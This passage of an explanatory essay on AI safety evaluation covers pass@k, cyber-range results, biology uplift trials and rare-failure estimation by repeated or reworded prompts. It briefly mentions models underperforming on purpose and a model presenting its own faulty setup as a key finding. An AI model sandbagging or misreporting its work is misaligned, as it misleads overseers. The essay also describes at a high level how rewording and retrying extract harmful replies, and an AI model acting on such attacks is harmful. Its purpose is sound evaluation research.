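An attacker may also need to succeed only once, even after many failures. Suppose two systems built like Systems A and B each succeed in 5% of their attempts at a suite's tasks. The uniform system has a 5% chance on every task, while the specialist always solves the same 5% of tasks and no others.

The arithmetic is that of the zero-failure bound, with p now the chance of solving one task on one attempt. The chance of at least one solve in k independent attempts, known as pass-at-k, is

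pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 100 attempts per task, a system that has a 5% chance of success on every attempt solves about 99% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.95^100). A system that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest still solves only 5%. Any other system with the same average falls between these extremes, so if a report gives only the 5% average, a persistent attacker might be able to get the system to complete anywhere from 5% to 99% of the tasks.

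Evaluators don't know p, but they can estimate pass@k from n attempts of which c succeeded. Imagine picking k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k that n items allow, and C(n − c, k) of those sets contain no success. So

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a system solves a task in two of ten attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and that formula's estimates are too low on average. The better estimate works only when k is no larger than n, so ten attempts don't directly give the chance of a solve in a hundred. A task that the system solves 5% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in ten attempts, and it then looks the same as a task the system can't do at all.

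A hundred attempts can be cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model. At those prices, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 with Claude or $119 with DeepSeek.

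The uniform system suits attackers who can retry undetected and can tell when they have succeeded. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can do both, since running an exploit shows whether it works. Retrying is much less useful to a novice in biology, who might get one sound protocol among a hundred and be unable to identify it without trying them all in a laboratory. The specialist suits an attacker who gets only one chance, for example against a network where a failed break-in sets off an alarm. If the job is one the specialist can do, it succeeds every time, while the uniform system fails 19 times in 20.

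### Threats that need every step

Isolated successes matter less when a threat requires a whole chain of steps. With one try at each step, the uniform system completes a chain of five different tasks with probability 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million. If the attacker can try each step up to 100 times and recognise success, the chance rises to 97%. If the five steps are like random draws from the suite, the specialist also has about a one in 3.2 million chance of being able to do them all, and retries don't help. The specialist becomes dangerous when it can do one step and a person can do the other four.

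An average can overstate a system's abilities as well as understate them. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects with thousands of messy input files. Graders checked each project against a list of criteria. Claude Fable 5 met the highest average share of criteria of any model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the projects. Someone who needs a whole project to be right would learn little from that average.

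AISI tests chains of steps directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from first entry to final goal. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks and completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 2 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

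Nobody could have predicted either figure from the other. If every step were as hard as an expert task and allowed one try, a model with a 71.4% success rate would complete all 32 steps about once in 48,000 runs. A 20% completion rate corresponds to roughly 95% success per step. But the steps in a range vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry a step within the same run.

Chain tests have their own weakness because their results can jump. If a chain has 32 independent steps, a system with a 90% chance of success at each step completes it 3% of the time, while a system with a 99% chance completes it 72% of the time. Scores can therefore stay at zero for a long time and then rise suddenly. AISI saw this on Zero Energy, its hardest range, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve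 Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in 11 of 11 finished runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, with a median cost of $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero may well have been accurate for that model in that setup, but it was not evidence of how soon a later model would solve the range.

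An AI system that can complete a cyber range may not be able to carry out a real attack. AISI has noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, although Zero Energy follows many defensive best practices.

### Solve rates by task family

The security firm Irregular tests models for OpenAI on three cyber suites. FrontierCyber uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges are narrow tasks in three families. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, just under 10%. The model also found and exploited serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in several real systems. A model can therefore fail most of the challenges in a suite and still have a dangerous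 capability.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its successor on a later version of the suite. The table shows each family's results beside the suite's average, and also includes AISI's result for a full chain.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
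| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, full chain (AISI) | No solves | 11 of 11 finished runs |

GPT-6 Astra scored 38% overall on FrontierCyber, with 63% on the Easy challenges and 0% on the Elite ones. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so people's expectations of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model can do. This matters for safety claims based on a model having solved "only the easier tasks".

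The new model improved greatly on most families but hardly at all on evasion, so an attacker who needs to stay hidden gained much less than the overall trend suggests. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which fits its score of zero on Elite challenges. But the same model completed Zero Energy, a network that AISI had deliberately hardened, in every finished run. The results are compatible because a well-configured network and a single well-defended product are different targets, but "hardened" needs to be defined before a score of zero can be treated as a general limit.

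Ranking models by the number of tasks they solved at least once can reverse their order by average score. GPT-6 Astra averaged as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or higher in all three Atomic families, but solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Irregular's earlier assessment reports that Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges. If the two sets of 22 are the same, Astra left more tasks unsolved despite its equal or higher averages, though the number of attempts may also have differed.

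The choice of suite matters at least as much as the choice of family. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another cyber test. Readers who saw only that score would think the model had mastered exploiting software, while those who saw only its FrontierCyber score would think it failed most of the time.

#### Similar indices, different work

Indices average over even more tasks because they combine many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, only four points below GPT-6 Astra's overall score, although it had no solves on Zero Energy and GPT-6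 Astra had a perfect record.

Epoch also grades models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models graded met the employee standard on any task.

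In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each piece of work by the share of rubric items it satisfied. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgment. Hong, Burnham and Bye had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a suite drops tasks once models can do them, models will continue to fail at everything left in it.

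According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks, so two tasks on which one model did very well and the other very badly could produce the whole 17-point gap. In the same round, a pair of models with similar index scores did tie on the real work. The tasks were also harmless office work. The comparison is relevant to dangerous capabilities only because it shows that models that tie on a broad index can still differ greatly on a particular kind of work.

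### How scoring rules move the average

Scoring choices affect average capability scores, as they do average safety scores. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, running 10 language models on 48,662 questions. The questions test knowledge and analysis rather than hands-on hacking. The researchers treated each score as the result of a series of choices about the questions, the prompt, the model's settings, how to extract an answer from the model's reply and how to average the results. They found 15 recurring faults in those choices, and a single fault could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

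One such choice is whether to give partial credit. A model that names three of a question's four correct answers scores 0 under all-or-nothing marking and 0.75 under partial credit. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two of the audited benchmarks, contain pairs of very similar tasks that differ in rules like this one and in whether they accept alternative names for the same attacker. The audit measured how well each pair agreed on the ranking of the 10 models and found agreement of 0.29 and 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Excluding ties, the two versions of a task put only about 63% of model pairs in the same order.

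All-or-nothing marking suits a threat in which a single mistake ruins the attempt, but partial credit is more informative when a person could finish what the model started. A low all-or-nothing average is therefore weak evidence that the model would be no help to a skilled attacker.

Changing the method for extracting answers moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median shift was 1.3 points. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the pipeline, nine of the 10 models still moved by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. They also found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks. On question-and-answer tests like these, a model that does well on one task usually does well on the others, so averaging loses less information than it does on FrontierCyber.

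### How weak elicitation hides a capability

A false negative is a result that shows no capability when the system has one. The largest error in the audit's settings was a false negative. One benchmark made models stop writing at the first line break. Most models had no trouble, but Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, reached a line break during the reasoning and returned nothing. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. Evaluators using a positive control would have missed the fault if the control was a model that answered straight away.

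Less dramatic shortfalls are common. A model may lack a tool the task requires, or use up its allowance of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes. AISI gave models 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with a larger token budget could therefore expect more solves than the test showed. According to The Decoder, AISI also said its tests may slightly underestimate models with downloadable weights, because nobody had tuned those models for the tests.

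Even a capable experimenter can mistake failures caused by the test setup for evidence about a model's abilities. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key result about what the models could do.

Weak elicitation lowers some solve rates more than others. Without a debugger, for example, a model might fail every task in one family and do as well as before in the other nine. The average would fall by at most 10 points, a seemingly modest error, but the model would appear completely unable to do the tasks in the family that needed the debugger. Evaluators have to ask what a better-equipped user would have supplied for each family with a low score, because adding a safety margin to the average wouldn't correct this error.

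A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case better tools and larger budgets may not be enough to bring the capability out.

### Trials in which people attempt the tasks

A solve rate describes a system working alone, but many of the feared misuses involve a person with limited skill who gets advice from a model and then has to act on it. Researchers can measure how much AI helps people succeed by running a randomised trial, in which they choose at random who may use it. The difference in success between the groups is called the uplift.

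Results depend heavily on which steps the task includes. CSIS describes an AISI study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The study tested written plans, and carrying one out also takes materials and manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial of biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert results. Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. The novices were failing to draw out abilities that the models had, so the trial measured their skill at using the models as much as it measured the models.

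In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

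Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant effect, but it did not rule out a large one in either direction. If the internet group's true completion rate was close to 6.6%, the upper end of the interval corresponds to a rate of about 17% with AI.

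The trial was small for such a rare outcome. Its planners chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Measures of partial progress were more informative, because more people reached the early steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, the most achievable of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A statistical model fitted to all five tasks after the trial estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong, Kleinman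 and colleagues interpret this as a modest benefit and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The AI models date from mid-2025, and later models and more practised users could do better.

### Gains for a few participants

The trial's average also gives little information about how gains are spread. Suppose AI guarantees success for one novice in 20 and does nothing for anyone else. With a base rate of 6.6%, completion would rise to 11.3%, or between three and four extra people in a group of 77. The odds of completion would rise by a factor of about 1.8, and a trial of this size would miss an effect that small more often than not.

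Gains for some people and losses for others can also cancel out in the average. Models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and a participant who trusted them might have done better without AI. Each person was in only one group, so nobody can observe how that person would have done in the other. The two completion rates still limit how many people AI could have helped to finish. Taken at face value, they imply that the share of people who would finish only with AI is between zero and 5.2%, because 5.2% of the people given AI finished. All four people who finished with AI may have needed it, while it caused a similar number of others to fail, and the average would look the same as if AI had helped no one.

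For growing cells, the same reasoning gives a wider range. At least 13.5% of people must have gained, because the groups differed by that much, and up to 44.7% could have, because that share failed without AI. Sampling error widens both ranges.

Researchers usually look for such differences by comparing effects between subgroups, for example people with more and less experience. These comparisons require far more participants than estimating the average effect. If a subgroup makes up a fraction f of the participants, a trial needs about 1/(f(1 − f)) times as many people to measure how the subgroup's effect differs from everyone else's as precisely as the original trial measured the average effect. That is four times as many for two equal halves, or about 610 people instead of 153, and 11 times as many for a subgroup of one in ten, or about 1,700. In the actual trial, a subgroup of one in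 ten would have had about eight people in each arm, and fewer than one of the eight would be expected to finish at the internet group's rate.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran subgroup tests only for the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They found no clear sign that the effect of AI varied with reasoning ability, experience in biology or previous use of language models. Participants' use of the models during the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but heavier users did not do significantly better. The trial had too few participants to rule out a large gain for a small group, and the tests covered only the traits that the researchers recorded.

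Researchers can learn more from the same number of participants by recruiting the group of concern from the start. If the worry is about trained biologists who lack one particular skill, testing 153 of them would give much more evidence about that risk than testing the handful who might turn up in a general sample. But the result applies only to people like them, and the researchers have to guess beforehand who stands to gain the most.

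## Experiments that repeat or reword the same prompt

A human trial can put each participant in only one group, but evaluators can give a language model the same prompt thousands of times and compare the replies. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them.

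If a prompt gets an unsafe reply once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who tries it three times will see only safe replies 99.7% of the time. The zero-failure bound also applies to repeated tries of a single prompt, so ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 3,000 safe replies in a row.

Repeating a prompt 20 times is enough to show that many verdicts are unstable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small models, at four temperatures, and had another model label each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from the full set of replies 92.5% of the time, so one answer is usually representative. Instability varied by topic. Of the prompts about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning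 that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT. The requests had none of the disguises that attackers add. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of more than 15 million replies. An automated judge scored the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

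| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful reply rose from 5 to about 232. With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but to more after about 1,000 replies per request. Llama-3.1-8B's failures were spread more thinly over more requests, like System A's, so which model is safer depends on how many times people ask.

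The right-hand column counts requests that produced at least one harmful reply, so it is not a failure rate across all replies. If each of those 232 requests had produced exactly one harmful reply, Llama-3.1-8B's average failure rate would have been 0.0074%, or about one reply in 13,500. The true average was higher because some requests produced far more than one harmful reply, but we can't calculate how much higher from the 74.0% figure. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of replies, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

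Counting requests with at least one harmful reply makes the result very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests that never produce a harmful reply would still appear to fail at least once. The Olmo-3-7B results put a rough limit on the false-alarm rate. Only 17.9% of its requests had a flagged reply, so if false alarms fall evenly across requests, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about two of its replies in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms alone would put Llama-3.1-8B at 17.9% as well, far below its measured 74.0%. This comparison is imperfect because judges mostly err on borderline text, and some models write more of it than others.

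### Twenty-five ways to ask

Real users won't phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request that were not meant to trick the target model. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, leaving 309 requests. The researchers then estimated each rewording's failure probability, using a method that needs fewer replies than direct sampling.

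Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For a request about demeaning people, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 14%.

The high figures are more trustworthy than the low ones. A sample of 10,000 replies is too small to confirm a rate of one in 8 million, but a rate of 28% shows up almost at once. When Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The second figure for each model comes from the worst of 25 wordings, so it describes what a persistent user could find rather than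 what a typical user would encounter.

A model may help more readily with a reworded prompt partly because the rewording makes the request milder. Angell and colleagues judged the rewordings to be generally equivalent in meaning, but at least one of their published examples leaves out the original's admission of an intent to deceive a shop.

The grammatical form of a request also affects refusal. In *Mood Matters* (2026), refusal rates for harmful requests were highest when the requests were phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). A benchmark written entirely as commands would therefore overstate how often the system refuses the same requests phrased as questions.

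A lower refusal rate doesn't always make a model's replies much more harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that changing a single word in harmful prompts made small models refuse less often, but raised a judge's harmfulness score by at most 0.04. A model can stop refusing and still give a useless or harmless answer, so researchers who test rewordings have to judge the content of the replies.

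These results complicate the earlier point that paraphrases add little evidence to a test. A system may fail on some paraphrases a thousand times as often as on others, but if evaluators ask each one only once, it will pass nearly all of them and the results will look redundant.

### Estimating a rare failure from fewer replies

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events, because drawing 10,000 replies to every wording of every request would take a great deal of compute. They drew replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrected their estimate for the alteration.

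Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x to a fixed prompt, and q(x) the probability that the altered version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model's failure probability, μ, is the total probability of its harmful replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

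The right-hand side is an average over replies from the altered version, in which each harmful reply counts for its likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. Evaluators can therefore estimate it by drawing k replies from the altered version, adding up the likelihood ratios of the harmful ones and dividing by k.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, one safe and two harmful (A and B). The original model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries. Both altered versions in the table do so half the time, but one keeps the original 4-to-1 ratio of A to B, while the other almost never gives B.

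| Reply | Original model | Balanced version | Weight | Lopsided version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.9% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Harmful, A | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 49.9% | 0.0016 |
| Harmful, B | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

With the balanced version, the expected value of one draw is 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.001, which is correct. With the lopsided version, it is 0.499 × 0.0016 + 0.001 × 0.2, which is also 0.001 apart from rounding. Both estimates are unbiased, or correct on average. This holds for any altered version that can produce every harmful reply the original can.

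The two versions differ greatly in variance, which is how much the estimate moves from one repetition to the next. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

variance = (μ²/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the probability that the altered version fails, and D measures how much its mix of harmful replies differs from the original's. The first part shrinks as failures become more common, and the second is zero when the mix is the same. In the example, r is 0.5 for both versions, but D is 0 for the balanced version and about 19.6 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided version's variance is 40 times as large.

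With 100 draws, the balanced version typically has an error of 10% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 replies for the same precision, and the lopsided version about 4,000. The lopsided version's errors are also hard to detect from the draws themselves. About nine times in ten, 100 draws from it contain no B, and the estimate is near 0.0008, which is 20% too low. In most of the remaining cases, a single B raises the estimate to about 0.0028.

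Angell and colleagues limited this risk by blending the altered version with the original, so every reply stayed possible, and by using a tenth of the requests to search for the version with the least variance. Their estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. They put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20, and report that about 500 replies can be enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless prompts, which they used to measure how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts.

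### How far to trust the estimates

The agreement covers only the failures that direct sampling could find. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, which were about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison is also noisy near its lower end, since a prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 tries has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 10,000 replies. Estimates far below that rate, including the estimate of one in 8 million, have not been checked directly.

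Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested importance sampling again on Llama-3.1-8B, using about 1,000 replies per estimate. The average estimates differed from the direct ones by 31%, 44% and 129% for requests from three categories of harm. But in two of the three cases, the altered version of the model failed less often than the original, when it is meant to fail more often. The large errors may therefore reflect a poor choice of altered version more than a flaw in importance sampling.

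Liu and colleagues' own method does not alter the model. It pauses partway through a batch of replies, copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards a rare failure and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weight given to each reply so that the estimate stays unbiased. Its errors on the same requests were 14%, 16% and 26%.

To choose a good altered version, Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure, and Yang and colleagues point out that these may be almost impossible to obtain for still rarer events. Yang and colleagues' method doesn't need such examples. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling on simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, with known probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. Even so, its estimates on a small model could be wrong by a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to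 distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar systems.

All of these methods depend on a judge that decides which replies are harmful. If the judge catches a share c of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

measured rate = f + (c − f) × true rate

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this formula to adjust the failure threshold that a system has to meet. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones reports a rate of 0.19%, and more than half of the replies it flags are safe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) concludes that false alarms distort the measured rate of rare events much more than missed cases do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise warns that raw judge scores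 overstate low rates, and recommends correcting them.

Importance sampling makes false alarms more disruptive. In the example with three replies, the safe reply has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and a harmful one from the balanced version has a ratio of 0.002. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply among 100 draws, the estimate would rise by 0.02, which is 20 times the true rate. Someone relying on a very low estimate should read the few replies that contribute most to it.

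Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a developer could use it on its own system but an outside auditor with ordinary access could not. Their experiments covered small models that answered one message at a time without a separate reasoning stage. They describe how to extend the mathematics to reasoning models and conversations but had not tested those extensions. The results don't show how often today's largest models fail on the same requests.

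### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Repeating prompts can be useful at a much smaller scale. Electronics engineers heat or shake components to make faults appear sooner, and Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing applies the same idea to language models by repeating prompts and raising the sampling temperature. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The benchmark-style test, which produced the scores of about 0.77 to 0.99, collected three replies per prompt at temperature 0. The longer test collected 100 replies at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

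GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored almost the same on the short test, at 0.989 and 0.978. On the long test, which took 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

The extra replies can't explain all of that difference. Averaging 100 replies instead of three should make a score more precise, but not systematically higher or lower, because both averages have the same expected value. Under the paper's scoring rule, Gemma's labels from the long test correspond to a score of about 0.88, not 0.978. The short and long tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge's labels were converted to scores.

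The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. The 19.5% includes replies that gave no harmful content but never explicitly refused. If only harmful replies count, Gemma's failure rate was 5.4%, about four times GPT-OSS-20B's 1.3%. The ratio rises to 11 when replies without an explicit refusal are included, then falls to 2.5 when incoherent text is added, because GPT-OSS-20B produced more of it than Gemma did.

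Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that failures were concentrated in a few prompts. With three replies per prompt-model pair, 14.4% of all replies failed, but 81.7% of pairs had no failures. If every prompt had carried the same risk for a given model, only about 64% of pairs would have had no failures. In the pairs with at least one failure, nearly 80% of replies failed.

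Most of these failures therefore resemble System B's more than System A's, because a few prompts fail nearly every time. Three replies per prompt are enough to expose these prompts if the test includes them. More repeats mainly help with prompts that fail occasionally. Broadwater found that estimates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 replies, which is enough to measure failure rates of several percent but far too few for rates near one in 10,000.

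Raising the temperature doesn't reliably speed up the search for failures. In a first round of tests on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the later comparison, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose to 0.8. Larsen also saw the lowest rate of full compliance at the highest temperature, and suggests that very random replies may be less coherent. Evaluators who want to know how a product behaves need to test it at the temperature its users will get.

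### Whether one failure in 10,000 matters

A developer could reasonably object that a harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 tries poses little practical risk, because almost nobody sends the same request 10,000 times, and a person who does may find the information faster elsewhere. Whether the objection holds depends on how many people ask, how bad the harm is, and whether they can try again.

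ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure that Liu and colleagues cite. The rates that Angell and colleagues measured apply only to harmful requests, and most messages are not harmful requests. At a rate of one harmful reply per 10,000 such requests, the system would give about 250 harmful replies a day if one message in 1,000 were a harmful request, and two or three if one in 100,000 were. Choosing between these estimates requires data on what users send.

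A count of 250 doesn't show how much harm results either, because many of the replies may do little damage. In one example from Angell and colleagues, a reply that met the threshold for harm opened with a warning and offered to describe the general steps of a minor forgery. A few hundred such replies a day might be tolerable. Yang and colleagues consider a different kind of failure, such as an agent deleting a company's live database. One in 10,000 is a high rate for harms that can't be reversed. If agents carried out a billion tasks a day, even a failure rate of one in a billion would mean about one such loss a day.

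An attacker who repeats a prompt without rewording it may need thousands of attempts to succeed. If the prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts on average, a hundred attempts have a 1% chance of producing one, and 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance. A provider may well notice and block someone who sends the same forbidden request thousands of times. But if a rewording raises the probability to 28% per attempt, five attempts succeed about 81% of the time. A rare failure on the original wording matters mostly as a sign that more effective wordings may exist, so a developer should test rewordings before dismissing it.

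Agents can repeat a prompt many times without any attacker. If a company has an agent do the same routine job 10,000 times a day, a one-in-10,000 failure will happen about once a day. If that failure deletes data, rerunning the job won't restore it.

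## Experiments that estimate failures on rare inputs

Rewording a request 25 times tests only that request, so it can't reveal a failure in a language that the test leaves out, like System B's. A red-teamer who tries many different inputs might find the failure, but red-teamers choose prompts that look likely to fail, so their success rate doesn't show how many ordinary prompts would fail. Random sampling measures how common failures are, but it seldom finds the rare ones. Several recent experiments try to find rare failures and measure how common they are, by steering the search towards failures or extrapolating from near misses while keeping track of the probabilities.

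### Rare outputs in very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the general problem of estimating how often a model's output has some property when that happens too rarely for random sampling to measure. The estimate is made from the model and an exact description of its inputs. Wu and Hilton wanted such estimates because a change in the mix of inputs can make a rare failure common. They drew inputs at random and always took the model's most likely next token, whereas Angell and colleagues fixed the request and let the reply vary.

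The experiments used tiny models with one to four layers (large models have dozens), and the rare event was only that the model's top choice was one particular token. One of the two approaches compared applies importance sampling to inputs instead of replies. It fails if its search never finds an input that produces the token.

The other approach uses activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing its answer. One version splits each input's activations into a part that pushes the model towards the token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can estimate the probability of an event that none of the thousand inputs produced. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, but in real activations they often don't.

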